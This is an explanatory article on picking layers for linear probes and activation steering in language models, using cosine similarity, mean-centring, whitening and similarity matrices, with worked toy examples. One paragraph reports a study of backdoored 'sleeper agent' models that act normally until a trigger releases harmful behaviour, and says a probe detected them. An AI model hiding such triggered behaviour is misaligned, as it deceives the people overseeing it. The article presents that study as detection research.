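# Choosing probe and steering layers in neural networks from representation geometry and cosine similarity

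## What it means to probe or steer at a layer

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Probing means training a simple classifier to read a property of the input from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true or whether a conversation has high stakes. Steering means changing the numbers while the network runs in order to change its behavior. Both require choosing a layer, and one layer can work far better than another. The obvious method is to try every layer and keep the best, but this takes a lot of compute for steering. Several research groups therefore treat each list as an arrow in space and try to predict which layers will work well from the arrows' lengths and the angles between them. Most of this work concerns language models.

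### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each one. You can draw a vector of two numbers as an arrow on paper, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, uses 4,096 numbers per token. The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama, and predicts the next token from the last layer's output.

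Almost all current language models share a design, the transformer, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's vector to another's. The second part, the MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds the result to what was already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running total, the residual stream, as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes it as an equation, which for a single token comes to

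hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Aₗ + Mₗ

where hₗ is the token's vector after layer l, and Aₗ and Mₗ are what attention and the MLP add at that layer. Working back to the bottom of the stack gives

hₗ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₗ + Mₗ)

with h₀ the vector that the model first looked up. (The notation leaves out a rescaling step that real models apply before each part.)

The activation of a token at layer l is this hₗ. At layer 0, the word "bank" has the same vector in every sentence. At later layers, attention has mixed in information from the surrounding words, so the activation for a river bank differs from the one for a lender. Activations at neighbouring layers tend to be similar because their sums share nearly all their terms. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a researcher can add a vector too.

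### One vector for a whole input

An input of fifty tokens has fifty activations at every layer, but a probe usually takes only one vector. A common choice is the last token's activation. In these models, a token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the entire input. Another common choice is the average activation over all the tokens, or over those in the relevant part of the text.

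Whether a last-token probe or an averaging probe works better depends on where in the text the evidence sits. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scoring each probe by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In their sycophancy data, a professor asserts something, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either goes along with it or gives the right answer. The replies follow a template and differ mainly in the final word. Last-token probes did best on this data, scoring 0.879 on a new subject, arithmetic, and averaging probes did worst. Averaging probes did better at recognising high-stakes conversations, where the clues are spread over the whole text. The best one scored 0.774 on unfamiliar conversations, against 0.687 for the better of the two last-token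 probes.

For steering, the best choice of tokens depends on the source text. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from different tokens and kept the rest of the method the same. When the source text was only a prompt asking for the behaviour, vectors from the last token succeeded 48% of the time on average across three models, compared with 33% for vectors averaged over tokens. When the source text also contained an answer showing the behaviour, last-token vectors succeeded 25% of the time and averaged vectors 43%. Their explanation is that the useful signal is at the point where the model is about to produce the behaviour, so a token at the end of a finished answer comes too late. A claim that layer 15 is the best layer is therefore incomplete without the tokens used.

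### Contrast pairs and cosine similarity

To find the direction that corresponds to a property, researchers usually start from pairs of inputs that differ only in that property, called contrast pairs. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs, for example, one input tells the model that it is honest and the other that it is deceptive, and both continue with the same half-finished sentence about Pluto. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal et al., 2026) uses multiple-choice questions, where one input ends in the answer letter that shows the behaviour and the other in the letter that does not. Subtracting one input's activation from the other's gives a difference vector, in which whatever the two inputs share largely cancels. The average of these vectors over all pairs is the difference in means, which equals the mean activation of the inputs with the property minus the mean activation of those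 without it.

A toy case with two numbers per activation makes the arithmetic visible:

| Pair | With the property | Without it | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (11, 5) | (10, 2) | (1, 3) |
| 2 | (10, 3) | (10, 0) | (0, 3) |
| 3 | (9, 1) | (10, −2) | (−1, 3) |
| Mean | (10, 3) | (10, 0) | (0, 3) |

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

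The dot product a · b multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. For the two members of pair 1 it is (11 × 10 + 5 × 2) / (12.08 × 10.20), or 0.97. These inputs are opposites on the property, yet their activations are more similar than the activations with the property in pairs 1 and 3, which score 0.95. This happens because the first number is close to 10 in every activation and dominates every dot product. Activations in real models share this trait, called anisotropy, to a lesser or greater degree, and it raises raw cosine values whatever the inputs are.

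Difference vectors mostly avoid this problem, because the subtraction removes the shared part. The difference vectors of pairs 1 and 2 have a cosine of 0.95, and those of pairs 1 and 3 have a cosine of 0.80. These cosines measure how similar the property's direction is across pairs.

### Probes

A linear probe gives each activation h a score by taking its dot product with a fixed direction w. Researchers usually get w in one of two ways.

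Logistic regression learns it. The probe outputs a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

and training adjusts w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The mass-mean probe needs no training. Its direction is the difference in means, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations with and without the property.

AUROC then measures how well the scores rank the examples. Take every possible pairing of one positive example with one negative example, and count the share in which the positive one scores higher:

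AUROC = (pairings the positive wins + ½ × ties) / (n⁺ × n⁻)

with n⁺ and n⁻ the numbers of positive and negative examples. In the toy case the mass-mean direction is (0, 3). The activations with the property score 15, 9 and 3, and those without it score 6, 0 and −6. The positive wins eight of the nine pairings, losing only 3 against 6, so the AUROC is 0.89. Bajwa and Poesio prefer this measure to plain accuracy because accuracy depends on a cut-off score, and no single cut-off is comparable between kinds of probe or between familiar and unfamiliar data.

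Logistic regression can do better on the same six points. With no penalty on the size of its weights, it finds the direction (−2, 1), along which all three positives score −17 and the negatives score −18, −20 and −22, giving an AUROC of 1. But this direction has a cosine of only 0.45 with the difference in means. It separates the classes by cancelling the spread among the positives, and it does not run from one class to the other. Moving along it from the negative mean, (10, 0), until the second coordinate matches that of the positive mean leads to (4, 3), which is far from any activation in the table.

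So the direction that best detects a property can be a poor one for steering, and Bajwa and Poesio found something like this. For deception and high-stakes conversations, logistic regression was the best detector on unfamiliar data, but the difference in means had the largest effect when they steered the model's yes-or-no judgement of a transcript. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, and they attribute the reversal at least partly to how the data was built.

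Barez and colleagues stress that a high probe score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Presence is enough for some purposes. For example, they describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt, sets off harmful behaviour. A direction taken from generic pairs, such as yes and no answers to "Are you doing something dangerous?", picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99.

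### Steering

Additive steering puts a vector into the stream at a chosen layer:

h → h + αv

The steering vector v is usually the difference in means at that layer, and α sets the strength. With α = 1, the toy activation (10, 0) becomes (10, 3), and the mean activation for inputs without the property moves to the mean for inputs with it. A negative α moves activations in the opposite direction. The later layers then compute on the altered vector, which changes the output.

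A steering push that is too small does nothing, and one that is too large makes the output incoherent. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy tests on arithmetic, a language model rated the coherence of the steered replies 9.21 out of 10 at a strength of α = 0.5, but 1.00, meaning gibberish, at α = 2. The useful range of strengths can differ from layer to layer.

### Why the layer matters

Each layer has its own activations and therefore its own difference in means. The same steering method can help at one layer and do harm at another. In *TOPOSTEER*, which proposes a geometric rule for choosing layers, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards conscientiousness one layer at a time. They built the vectors from about 700 contrast pairs and measured the probability the model gave to the conscientious answer on 100 held-out questions. That probability was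 82.06% without steering. Steering at early layers barely changed it, steering at layer 15 raised it, and steering at some other layers lowered it.

The gaps are wider on a smaller model in the same paper, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers numbered from 0. Its unsteered probability for the same trait was 69.41%. Steering at layer 21 lowered this to about 61%, but steering at layer 23 raised it to 73.56%, and steering at layer 35, the last layer, raised it to 77.87%.

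The Qwen result, where the last layer beat both of the others, does not fit the explanation that early layers have not yet computed the trait and late layers leave too little of the network to act on the steering. That explanation may be right for many behaviours, but it also does not predict that layers 21 and 23 would fall on opposite sides of the baseline. An older practice is to steer somewhere around the middle of the network. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) finds that the effective region depends heavily on the concept, and warns that testing at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when a strong effect exists at another layer.

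### What it costs to try every layer

A layer sweep tries every candidate layer and compares the results. For probes, a sweep takes little computation. One pass of the text through the model yields the activations at all layers, and linear probes are quick to fit to stored activations. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, cross-validated a mass-mean probe at all 32 layers of their model.

Steering, unlike probing, requires a fresh run for each combination of layer and strength, because each combination changes the model's computation. Hundia and colleagues count 22 candidate layers and 5 strengths, which makes 110 steered runs for one behaviour on one model. With multiple-choice questions, the model only has to produce an answer letter. When it writes freely, it must answer 32 validation prompts in every run, and a second language model grades each answer once for the behaviour and once for fluency.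 That makes 3,520 generated answers and 7,040 grades. The search must be repeated for each new behaviour or model, because the best layer often changes.

Steering at several layers at once makes the search much larger. There are L! / (K! (L − K)!) ways to choose K layers out of L. For three layers out of 32, there are 4,960 combinations to test at each steering strength. Nguyen and colleagues call such a search impractical.

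Geometry is attractive because scoring layers with it takes no extra model runs. Running the contrast pairs through the model to build a steering vector already produces the difference vectors at every layer, and the scores can be calculated from those. A score that narrowed the 22 candidate layers to three would cut Hundia and colleagues' 110 runs to 15, provided that a good layer is among the three.

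## Measuring and removing the direction that all inputs share

Every activation in the toy case had a first number near 10, which raised the cosines between them. In real models, the shared part is often much larger than the part that differs between inputs. Anyone who compares layers by cosine needs to know how much of each cosine comes from the shared part, and how to remove that part without losing the property they are looking for.

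### Why unrelated inputs look similar

Split each activation at a layer into the mean over many inputs, m, and whatever is left for that particular input, v:

h = m + v

The leftovers average to zero by construction. Let M be the squared length of m, and V the average squared length of v. For two unrelated inputs, the dot product expands into four terms:

h · h′ = m · m + m · v′ + v · m + v · v′

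The first term is M. The other three average to zero over many pairs, because the leftovers of unrelated inputs are independent of each other. By the same argument, the average squared length of an activation is M + V. If the activations at a layer have similar lengths, this gives

average cosine ≈ M / (M + V)

The average cosine is therefore 0.5 when M equals V and 0.9 when M is nine times V. In the toy case, the mean is (10, 1.5), so M is 102.25, and V is 5.25. The formula gives 0.95. Averaging the cosines of all 15 pairs gives the same value.

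Two random vectors with no preferred direction have a cosine that averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along axis 1, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector, scaled to length 1. Since no direction is special, this coordinate averages 0, and its square averages 1/d because the squares of all d coordinates add up to 1. A Llama-3-8B activation has 4,096 numbers, so for random vectors of that size the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 between two such vectors would be extremely unlikely, at more than six standard deviations from 0.

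This yardstick is too strict for real activations, even after the mean is gone, because the leftovers vary much more in some directions than in others. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in order of size. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along them, the cosine between two unrelated leftovers has a standard deviation of about

√(λ₁² + λ₂² + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

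After the mean is removed, the cosine between two unrelated activations has a standard deviation of 1/√d only when the variance is the same in all d directions. If 100 directions hold nearly all the variance in equal parts, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a cosine of 0.1 is not evidence that two activations are related.

### Two measures for each layer

The random-pair cosine is the average cosine between randomly paired inputs:

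random-pair cosine = (1/N) × [cos(h₁, h₁′) + … + cos(h_N, h_N′)]

The mean-norm ratio compares the length of the mean with the mean of the lengths:

mean-norm ratio = ‖mean of h‖ / mean of ‖h‖

The mean-norm ratio and the random-pair cosine are both near 1 when a shared direction dominates and near 0 when there is none. In the notation above, the mean-norm ratio is roughly √M / √(M + V), so it should be close to the square root of the random-pair cosine.

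Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, measured both in three models trained on code. Their inputs were 7,735 solutions to programming problems in 11 languages. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each solution and drew 10,000 random pairs per layer. The last column below is the square root of the first, and it matches their mean-norm ratios to within about 0.01:

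| Model | Random-pair cosine, lowest to highest layer | Mean-norm ratio | Square root of the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.94–0.98 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.97–0.99 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.74–0.97 | 0.85–0.99 | 0.86–0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.84–0.95 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.92–0.97 |

The mean-norm ratio and the random-pair cosine normally agree, so a large gap between them suggests that activation lengths vary a lot. A few very long activations can pull the mean towards themselves and so distort the mean-norm ratio. They affect the random-pair cosine less because it ignores length. The average cosine can also be computed without sampling pairs, because if every activation is scaled to length 1, the squared length of their average equals the average cosine over all pairs, including each input paired with itself.

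The average cosine depends heavily on which vectors are compared. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) studied Mamba-130M, a small language model that updates a running state token by token instead of using attention. They fed it ten unrelated sentences, and the final states had an average cosine of 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree. When they averaged the model's output vectors over the tokens of each sentence, the cosine was 0.453, or about 63 degrees. But on 1,500 sentence pairs from a standard similarity test, the averaged outputs had an average cosine of 0.9966. Wagh and Singh do not explain this gap. The pairs in that test are often related in meaning, but this hardly seems enough to account for it.

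A cosine of 0.9999 makes M about 10,000 times V, so the mean is about 100 times as long as the differences between inputs. Those differences can still carry information. A probe on the final states reached 79.0% on a two-way sentiment test, but on a test of whether sentences are grammatical, it gave all 1,043 validation sentences the same label. Wagh and Singh attribute this to the nearly constant input. They did not try subtracting the mean, and their probe's first step rescales each vector on its own, which leaves the shared direction in place. Numerical precision also matters here, because numbers just below 1 in the common 16-bit format are about 0.0005 apart, so 0.9999 rounds to 1.

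Averaging over tokens usually raises the cosine, because individual tokens' differences from the mean partly cancel while the mean stays. This may partly explain why two measurements of related models differ so much. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, compared single-token activations on web text and found a large shared part in GPT-J but a much smaller one in Llama 2. In Diera and colleagues' test of CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, the cosine never fell below 0.74. They averaged over tokens and used only code, and both choices shrink the variation around the mean relative to the mean itself. CodeLlama's extra training may also have contributed.

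### Where the shared direction comes from

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) brought the problem to wide attention. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also had a shared direction in nearly every layer.

Rare words don't fully explain why inputs share a direction. An early explanation was that training keeps pushing the vectors of rare or unused words in the same direction, which makes the whole space drift. Models that read single characters or bytes should then have little drift, since they have almost no rare symbols. But Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that character- and byte-level models had at least one layer with a strong shared direction, and in some it was stronger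 than in word-based models. Speech models had an average cosine of at least 0.2 at every layer. Results for vision transformers were mixed, with almost no shared direction in two of them, and most convolutional vision networks had only a weak one.

Attention weights come from dot products between two sets of vectors computed from the activations, called queries and keys. When Godey and colleagues added a shared vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer block, longer shared vectors made attention sharper, meaning more concentrated on a few tokens. In checkpoints saved during the training of BERT models, the average query and average key drifted along the same line, in the same or opposite directions, as attention sharpened. They suggest that training favours sharp attention and that drifting along a common line is an easy way to get the large dot products it requires. The evidence is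 consistent with this explanation, but the checkpoints come from one family of text models and cannot show that the drift arises because it sharpens attention.

A longer mean does not always come with a higher average cosine. In several models, including the speech model HuBERT, Godey and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two across layers. This can happen because the cosine depends on M relative to V, and both can grow together. Such growth is common. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) tracked average activations through five models, including GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 2B, and note that the length of the residual stream typically grows steadily with depth. So a longer mean at layer 20 than at layer 10 does not show that cosines at layer 20 are more inflated, because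 the inflation depends on the ratio of M to V.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), cited by Adler and colleagues, found that a few coordinates dominate similarity measures while contributing little to what the model does. If those coordinates also vary a lot between inputs, they can still dominate the cosine after the mean is subtracted.

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) point out in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* that the average cosine does not measure isotropy, which strictly means that a set of vectors varies equally in all directions. The average cosine is about 0 for any data with a mean of zero, even if all the variation lies along a single line. A low average cosine after centring therefore shows only that the centring worked.

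### Four corrections

The corrections below all subtract the mean and differ in how much else they remove or rescale. sⱼ is the standard deviation of coordinate j, C is the covariance matrix (the table of how each pair of coordinates varies together), and u₁, u₂, … are the unit-length principal components.

| Correction | Corrected activation | Numbers to estimate for 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
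| Centring | h − m | 4,096 |
| Standardising | (hⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ for each coordinate j | 8,192 |
| Whitening | C^(−1/2) (h − m) | about 8.4 million |
| Removing the top k components | (h − m), minus its projections on u₁ to u_k | 4,096 × (k + 1) |

Ethayarajh used an even simpler correction, subtracting the layer's random-pair cosine from every other cosine. Without it, an average cosine of 0.95 between a word's activations in different sentences would suggest that they are nearly identical, even if random words score 0.99. The subtraction moves the zero point but doesn't change the scale, so at such a layer all the useful variation still lies within about 0.01 of the baseline.

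### Centring

Centring means subtracting the mean before computing any cosine, and it needs little data. The average over n independent inputs differs from the true mean by an error with a squared length of about V/n, where V is the total variance. The length of the mean doesn't affect this error. After centring, the error is the only part that all inputs still share, which gives an average cosine of 1/(n + 1), or about 0.01 with 100 reference inputs. The inputs have to be independent, so 100 tokens from one document are not enough.

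Centring makes cosine similarities misleading when the reference set is small and consists of the inputs being compared. Any two inputs centred on their own mean have a cosine of exactly −1. For n inputs, the average cosine between pairs is about −1/(n − 1).

Something similar happens with groups. If a share p of the reference inputs have the property, the centred class means are

μ⁺ − m = (1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

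μ⁻ − m = −p(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Subtracting their shared mean from two group means leaves vectors that point in opposite directions for any data, so a plot in which "honest" and "deceptive" point opposite ways after centring is not evidence of anything. With more than two groups, the effect is weaker but remains. Each of Diera and colleagues' 11 programming languages must have a negative cosine with at least one other, because the centred groups average to zero.

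Centring matters when a method takes cosines between the activations themselves. It does not change difference vectors, the difference in means or straight-line distances between activations. A logistic regression probe can offset the shift by adjusting its constant b.

Centring on the overall mean also leaves differences between pairs in place, even when they are unrelated to the property. In the toy case, pair 1 has high values and pair 3 has low ones for reasons unrelated to the property. After centring, the two members of pair 1 still have a cosine of 0.96, although they are opposites on the property, and the activations with the property in pairs 1 and 3 now have a cosine of −0.68.

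Centring removes the signal for a property when every reference input has that property. If a researcher has only deceptive prompts and centres their activations on the mean of those activations, the subtraction removes whatever deception adds to all of them.

### The mean belongs to a reference set

A layer's mean activation depends on the texts and on whether the researcher uses the last token or an average over tokens. Diera and colleagues subtracted the mean of all the code when they compared programming languages with each other, and the mean of the code and English together when they compared code with English problem descriptions. The same Python program therefore had a different centred activation in each comparison. Subtracting the code-only mean removed what all the code had in common, while subtracting the joint mean kept the contrast between code and English that they were measuring.

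If all the prompts in a test follow one template, subtracting a mean computed from general web text leaves the template's contribution in, and every cosine stays high. A mean from prompts in the same template removes that contribution and is usually better for comparing the prompts with each other, as long as the reference prompts are balanced on the property being studied. The reference inputs should also be separate from the test data. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, computed the mean from training words only and subtracted it from both training and test words.

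A centred cosine is about as hard to interpret as a raw one if its reference set isn't described. Readers need to know which texts the set contains, how many there are, and which layer and tokens the activations came from.

### When centring changes little

Schiekiera and colleagues also show that centring can matter less than people often assume. They computed the cosine between the activations of word pairs, drawn from 5,000 common nouns, at every layer of eight chat models. They then tried to predict these cosines for new words from five other similarity scores. Two came from the model's own answers in word-association tests, two from older language models, and one from the activations of the other seven chat models.

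The prediction worked best at layers of comparable depth with and without centring. At the best layer, the average R² (the share of the variation that the prediction explains) was 0.691 with centring and 0.665 without. The gap was wider when averaged over all layers, at 0.587 with centring and 0.503 without.

They report this without explaining it, but the formula suggests a reason. Dividing the four-term dot product by M + V gives

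raw cosine ≈ M/(M + V) + V/(M + V) × centred cosine + (m · v + m · v′)/(M + V)

The first part is a constant for the layer, and the second is the centred cosine shrunk by a fixed factor. Neither the constant nor the factor affects a correlation or the fit of a regression with its own intercept and slope. The third part differs for every word, because some words lie further along the mean than others. It acts as noise when the aim is to compare meanings, and centring removes most of it, which would account for the gain in R².

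Centring may therefore be unnecessary in a study that correlates similarities or looks only for the layer where the correlation peaks, but it is needed in one that applies the same cut-off to all layers or ranks layers by their average cosine. At a layer where M/(M + V) is 0.95, the uncentred cosine is 0.90 for inputs whose centred vectors are opposite and 1.00 for inputs whose vectors are identical. Small effects can also shrink without centring. In the same experiment, the gain from adding one of the word-association tests, in which the model picked the two most related words out of 16, was 0.022 with centring and 0.004 without.

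### Centring a steering vector

Some behaviours, such as writing fantasy stories, have no natural opposite to use in contrast pairs. Averaging the activations of examples of the behaviour gives its direction plus the mean shared by all inputs, and the shared mean can easily be the larger part.

Jorgensen and colleagues subtract the mean activation of general text from the average:

v = μ(examples) − μ(general text)

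One test of centring used GPT-2 XL and 200 stories in each of three genres: fantasy, science fiction and sports. The words whose output vectors had the largest dot products with a genre's vector were taken to show what that vector represented. At layer 29, the uncentred vectors gave the same five words in the same order for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the fantasy vector gave words such as "enchanted" and "magical", the science fiction vector gave "interstellar", and the sports vector gave "victorious".

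Centring also improved steering. Researchers built vectors from examples of six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and added them at layer 15 of GPT-J, an open model from 2021. The model got 45.7% of answers right on average with centred vectors, compared with 29.2% with uncentred ones. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and English-to-French translation. Centring did not help at every layer, and the strength of the shared direction at a layer did not seem to predict where it would help. The random-pair cosine indicates how far to distrust raw cosines, but a low value does not mean the layer is a good place to steer.

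### Standardising each coordinate

Standardising centres each coordinate and divides it by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate counts equally. It is meant to correct for the dominant coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel described. If 4,095 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 100, that one holds 71% of V, and the centred cosine between two inputs mostly reflects whether both inputs fall on the same side of that coordinate's average.

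A few hundred inputs are enough to estimate a coordinate's standard deviation to within about 5%, unless the coordinate has rare extreme values, as the dominant ones sometimes do. In one check, Adler and colleagues instead left out the dominant coordinates entirely, and their predictions of average activations improved.

Standardising can weaken the signal in two ways. It shrinks the signal when the property lies mainly in a high-variance coordinate, and it amplifies the noise in coordinates that barely vary until that noise counts as much as everything else. It also rescales only along the coordinate axes, so it leaves a dominant direction almost unchanged when that direction is spread over thousands of coordinates that each vary by a modest amount.

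### Whitening

Whitening corrects for such directions by rotating the centred activations onto their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation, which gives the activations equal variance in every direction.

Whitening can make a large difference to simple classifiers such as nearest-class-mean, which assigns an input to the class whose mean activation is closest. For example, suppose two classes have true means 2 apart along one axis, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A second axis has a standard deviation of 20 and is unrelated to the classes. With 25 examples per class, chance shifts each estimated mean by about 4 along the second axis, so the classifier's decisions depend mostly on noise. After whitening, the means are about 1.4 apart along the first axis, and the typical error in each estimated mean along the second is 0.2.

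In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) report a jump of this kind in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes text, audio and images. Their inputs expressed one of five emotions, so random guessing would be 20% accurate. Classifying raw activations by the nearest class mean was 24% to 40% accurate, because the largest one or two principal components dominated all the class means. After whitening, accuracy rose above 90%. If they measured closeness by straight-line distance, the shared mean cancels, so the gain must come from the rescaling.

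The number needs careful interpretation because Wang and colleagues had only 375 inputs, 125 of each type, while each activation has 3,584 numbers. A covariance matrix from 375 inputs can describe variation in at most 374 directions. The variance in all other directions is zero, so whitening has to divide by zero there.

Whitening can mislead when there are few inputs relative to the number of dimensions. Three points in a plane, whitened using their own covariance, always form an equilateral triangle, because no other triangle has equal variance in every direction. Likewise, n points in n − 1 or more dimensions end up at equal distances from each other if whitening uses only the directions in which they vary. Every pair of inputs then has the same cosine, −1/(n − 1), so a similarity matrix shows no differences between pairs. Worse, a nearest-class-mean classifier that builds its means from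 these points and then classifies the same points gets all of them right, even if the labels are random. This happens because each point is part of its own class's mean, which brings that mean closer to it.

Wang and colleagues fitted the whitening on training activations and measured the accuracy of their probes with five-fold cross-validation, which tests on inputs left out of training. This guards against the worst of this problem if they refitted the whitening inside each fold, but they do not state in their method section whether they did, or how they handled the directions with no variance. The 0.90 accuracy may well be sound. A quick check would be to shuffle the emotion labels and repeat the whole procedure, which should lower the accuracy to about 20% if the procedure is sound.

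The standard remedy for too little data is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a more stable one:

C_shrunk = (1 − ζ) C + ζ S

Here ζ is between 0 and 1, and S comes from a larger set of activations. Without such a set, one can add a small multiple of the identity matrix to C, which gives every direction at least a little variance. Rudman and Eickhoff tested the problem on artificial data with 768 dimensions. They scored how evenly the data varied on a scale from 0 to 1, where the true score was 0.86. Samples not much larger than 768 points gave scores that were too low. Mixing in a covariance matrix from 75,000 other points made the scores far more stable, even for samples of 700. They advise using many more points than dimensions, which for a model with 4,096 dimensions means tens of thousands of independent inputs.

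Even with enough data, whitening can make a property hard to detect with cosine similarity. A property that accounts for 30% of the variance between inputs strongly influences centred cosines. After full whitening in 4,096 dimensions, its direction has 1/4,096 of the variance, the same as every direction that holds only noise. A probe can still find the property given enough labelled examples, but the property will barely affect the cosine between two whole activations. Whitening therefore suits classifiers better than similarity matrices, and keeping only the leading components before whitening is often safer than whitening all of them.

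An even spread of activations isn't a goal in itself. In Rudman and Eickhoff's experiments on three models and nine tasks, making the spread less even during further training tended to improve performance.

### Removing the largest components

The last correction centres the activations and then subtracts their projections onto the top few principal components. Unlike whitening, it does not rescale the remaining directions. It comes from work on older word vectors, and according to Rudman and Eickhoff, Mu and colleagues improved those vectors' scores on word-similarity tests by removing several top components. Later papers applied variants to language models, but Rudman and Eickhoff note that most of these papers also tested only on word similarity.

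Removing the top principal components takes far less data than whitening, because only those components have to be estimated accurately. A few hundred inputs can be enough when those components have clearly larger variances than the rest. When the second and third components have similar variances, their estimates can swap or mix from one sample of inputs to the next, so removing exactly two becomes arbitrary.

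Removing the top component is the correction most likely to delete the property itself. The top component is the direction in which the reference set varies most, and in a set of contrast pairs that direction may be the property. In the toy case, the top component of the six activations is about (0.14, 0.99), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the difference in means, (0, 3). Removing it cuts the length of the difference in means from 3 to 0.42, and what remains points almost entirely along the first axis, which is unrelated to the property.

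One precaution is to compute the components from neutral text in which the property does not vary. Another is to take the cosine between each component and the difference in means, and to remove only the components with a low cosine. Wang and colleagues removed the top two components of their emotion data from each steering vector to separate the emotion from the main axes of variation, but a plain class-mean direction steered towards joy about equally well.

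## Computing and reading a similarity matrix for each layer

Subtracting the shared mean leaves the part of each activation that distinguishes that input from the others, so the inputs can now be compared. A similarity matrix contains the cosine between every pair of inputs at one layer. If inputs with a property are more similar to each other than to the rest, the property accounts for a noticeable share of the variation at that layer. Running the inputs through the network once gives a matrix for every layer.

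### Building the matrix

1. Choose inputs with and without the property, in equal numbers, and match them on topic, length and format. Any systematic difference between the classes will affect the matrix, whether or not it is the property.
2. Run each input through the model once and save one vector per input at every layer, always from the same token position or the same kind of average. For 200 inputs to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this takes about 105 megabytes.
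3. At each layer, subtract the mean activation m of a balanced reference set.
4. Compute the cosine for every pair of inputs i and j:

   Sᵢⱼ = (hᵢ − m) · (hⱼ − m) / (‖hᵢ − m‖ ‖hⱼ − m‖)

5. Sort the rows and columns by class. With contrast pairs, keep the pairs in the same order within each class.

Equal class sizes matter because centring leaves the mean of the smaller class further from zero. If 10% of the reference inputs have the property, dot products within the small class average 0.81 times the squared length of the difference between the class means, compared with 0.01 times within the large class, so the small class looks far more uniform only because it has fewer inputs.

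On a colour plot, a property that dominates the geometry produces two bright squares along the diagonal and two dark squares beside them. A single bright square usually means that one class is uniform and the other is varied, which is common when the second class is "everything else". With contrast pairs, a bright line often runs through the dark squares, parallel to the diagonal, because the two partners in each pair share their topic and most of their wording.

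For the toy case from the first section, with P for the activations with the property and N for those without, the matrix is:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | N1 | N2 | N3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | – | 0.96 | −0.68 | 0.96 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| P2 | 0.96 | – | −0.45 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| P3 | −0.68 | −0.45 | – | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| N1 | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.45 | – | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| N2 | −0.96 | −1.00 | 0.45 | −1.00 | – | 1.00 |
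| N3 | −0.96 | −1.00 | 0.45 | −1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The matrix does not split into P and N. It groups P1 and P2 with N1, and N2 and N3 with P3.

### Turning the picture into a number

The simplest summary is the gap:

gap = average same-class cosine − average different-class cosine

The other common summary is the AUROC over pairs, the chance that a random same-class pair has a higher cosine than a random different-class pair. Both summaries exclude the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself. With contrast pairs, it is also best to exclude the comparison between the two partners, because their shared wording raises the different-class average.

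In the toy case, the gap over all off-diagonal entries is about −0.03 and the AUROC over pairs is 0.49, which is about chance. On the same six activations, the mass-mean probe had an AUROC of 0.89 and logistic regression separated the classes perfectly. The centred cosine here mostly reflects whether a point lies above or below the mean on the second axis, and P3 and N1 are on the wrong side. A probe classifies one input at a time, but a pair is similar because of its shared class only if both inputs are on the correct side, so the signal is weaker in pairs than in single inputs.

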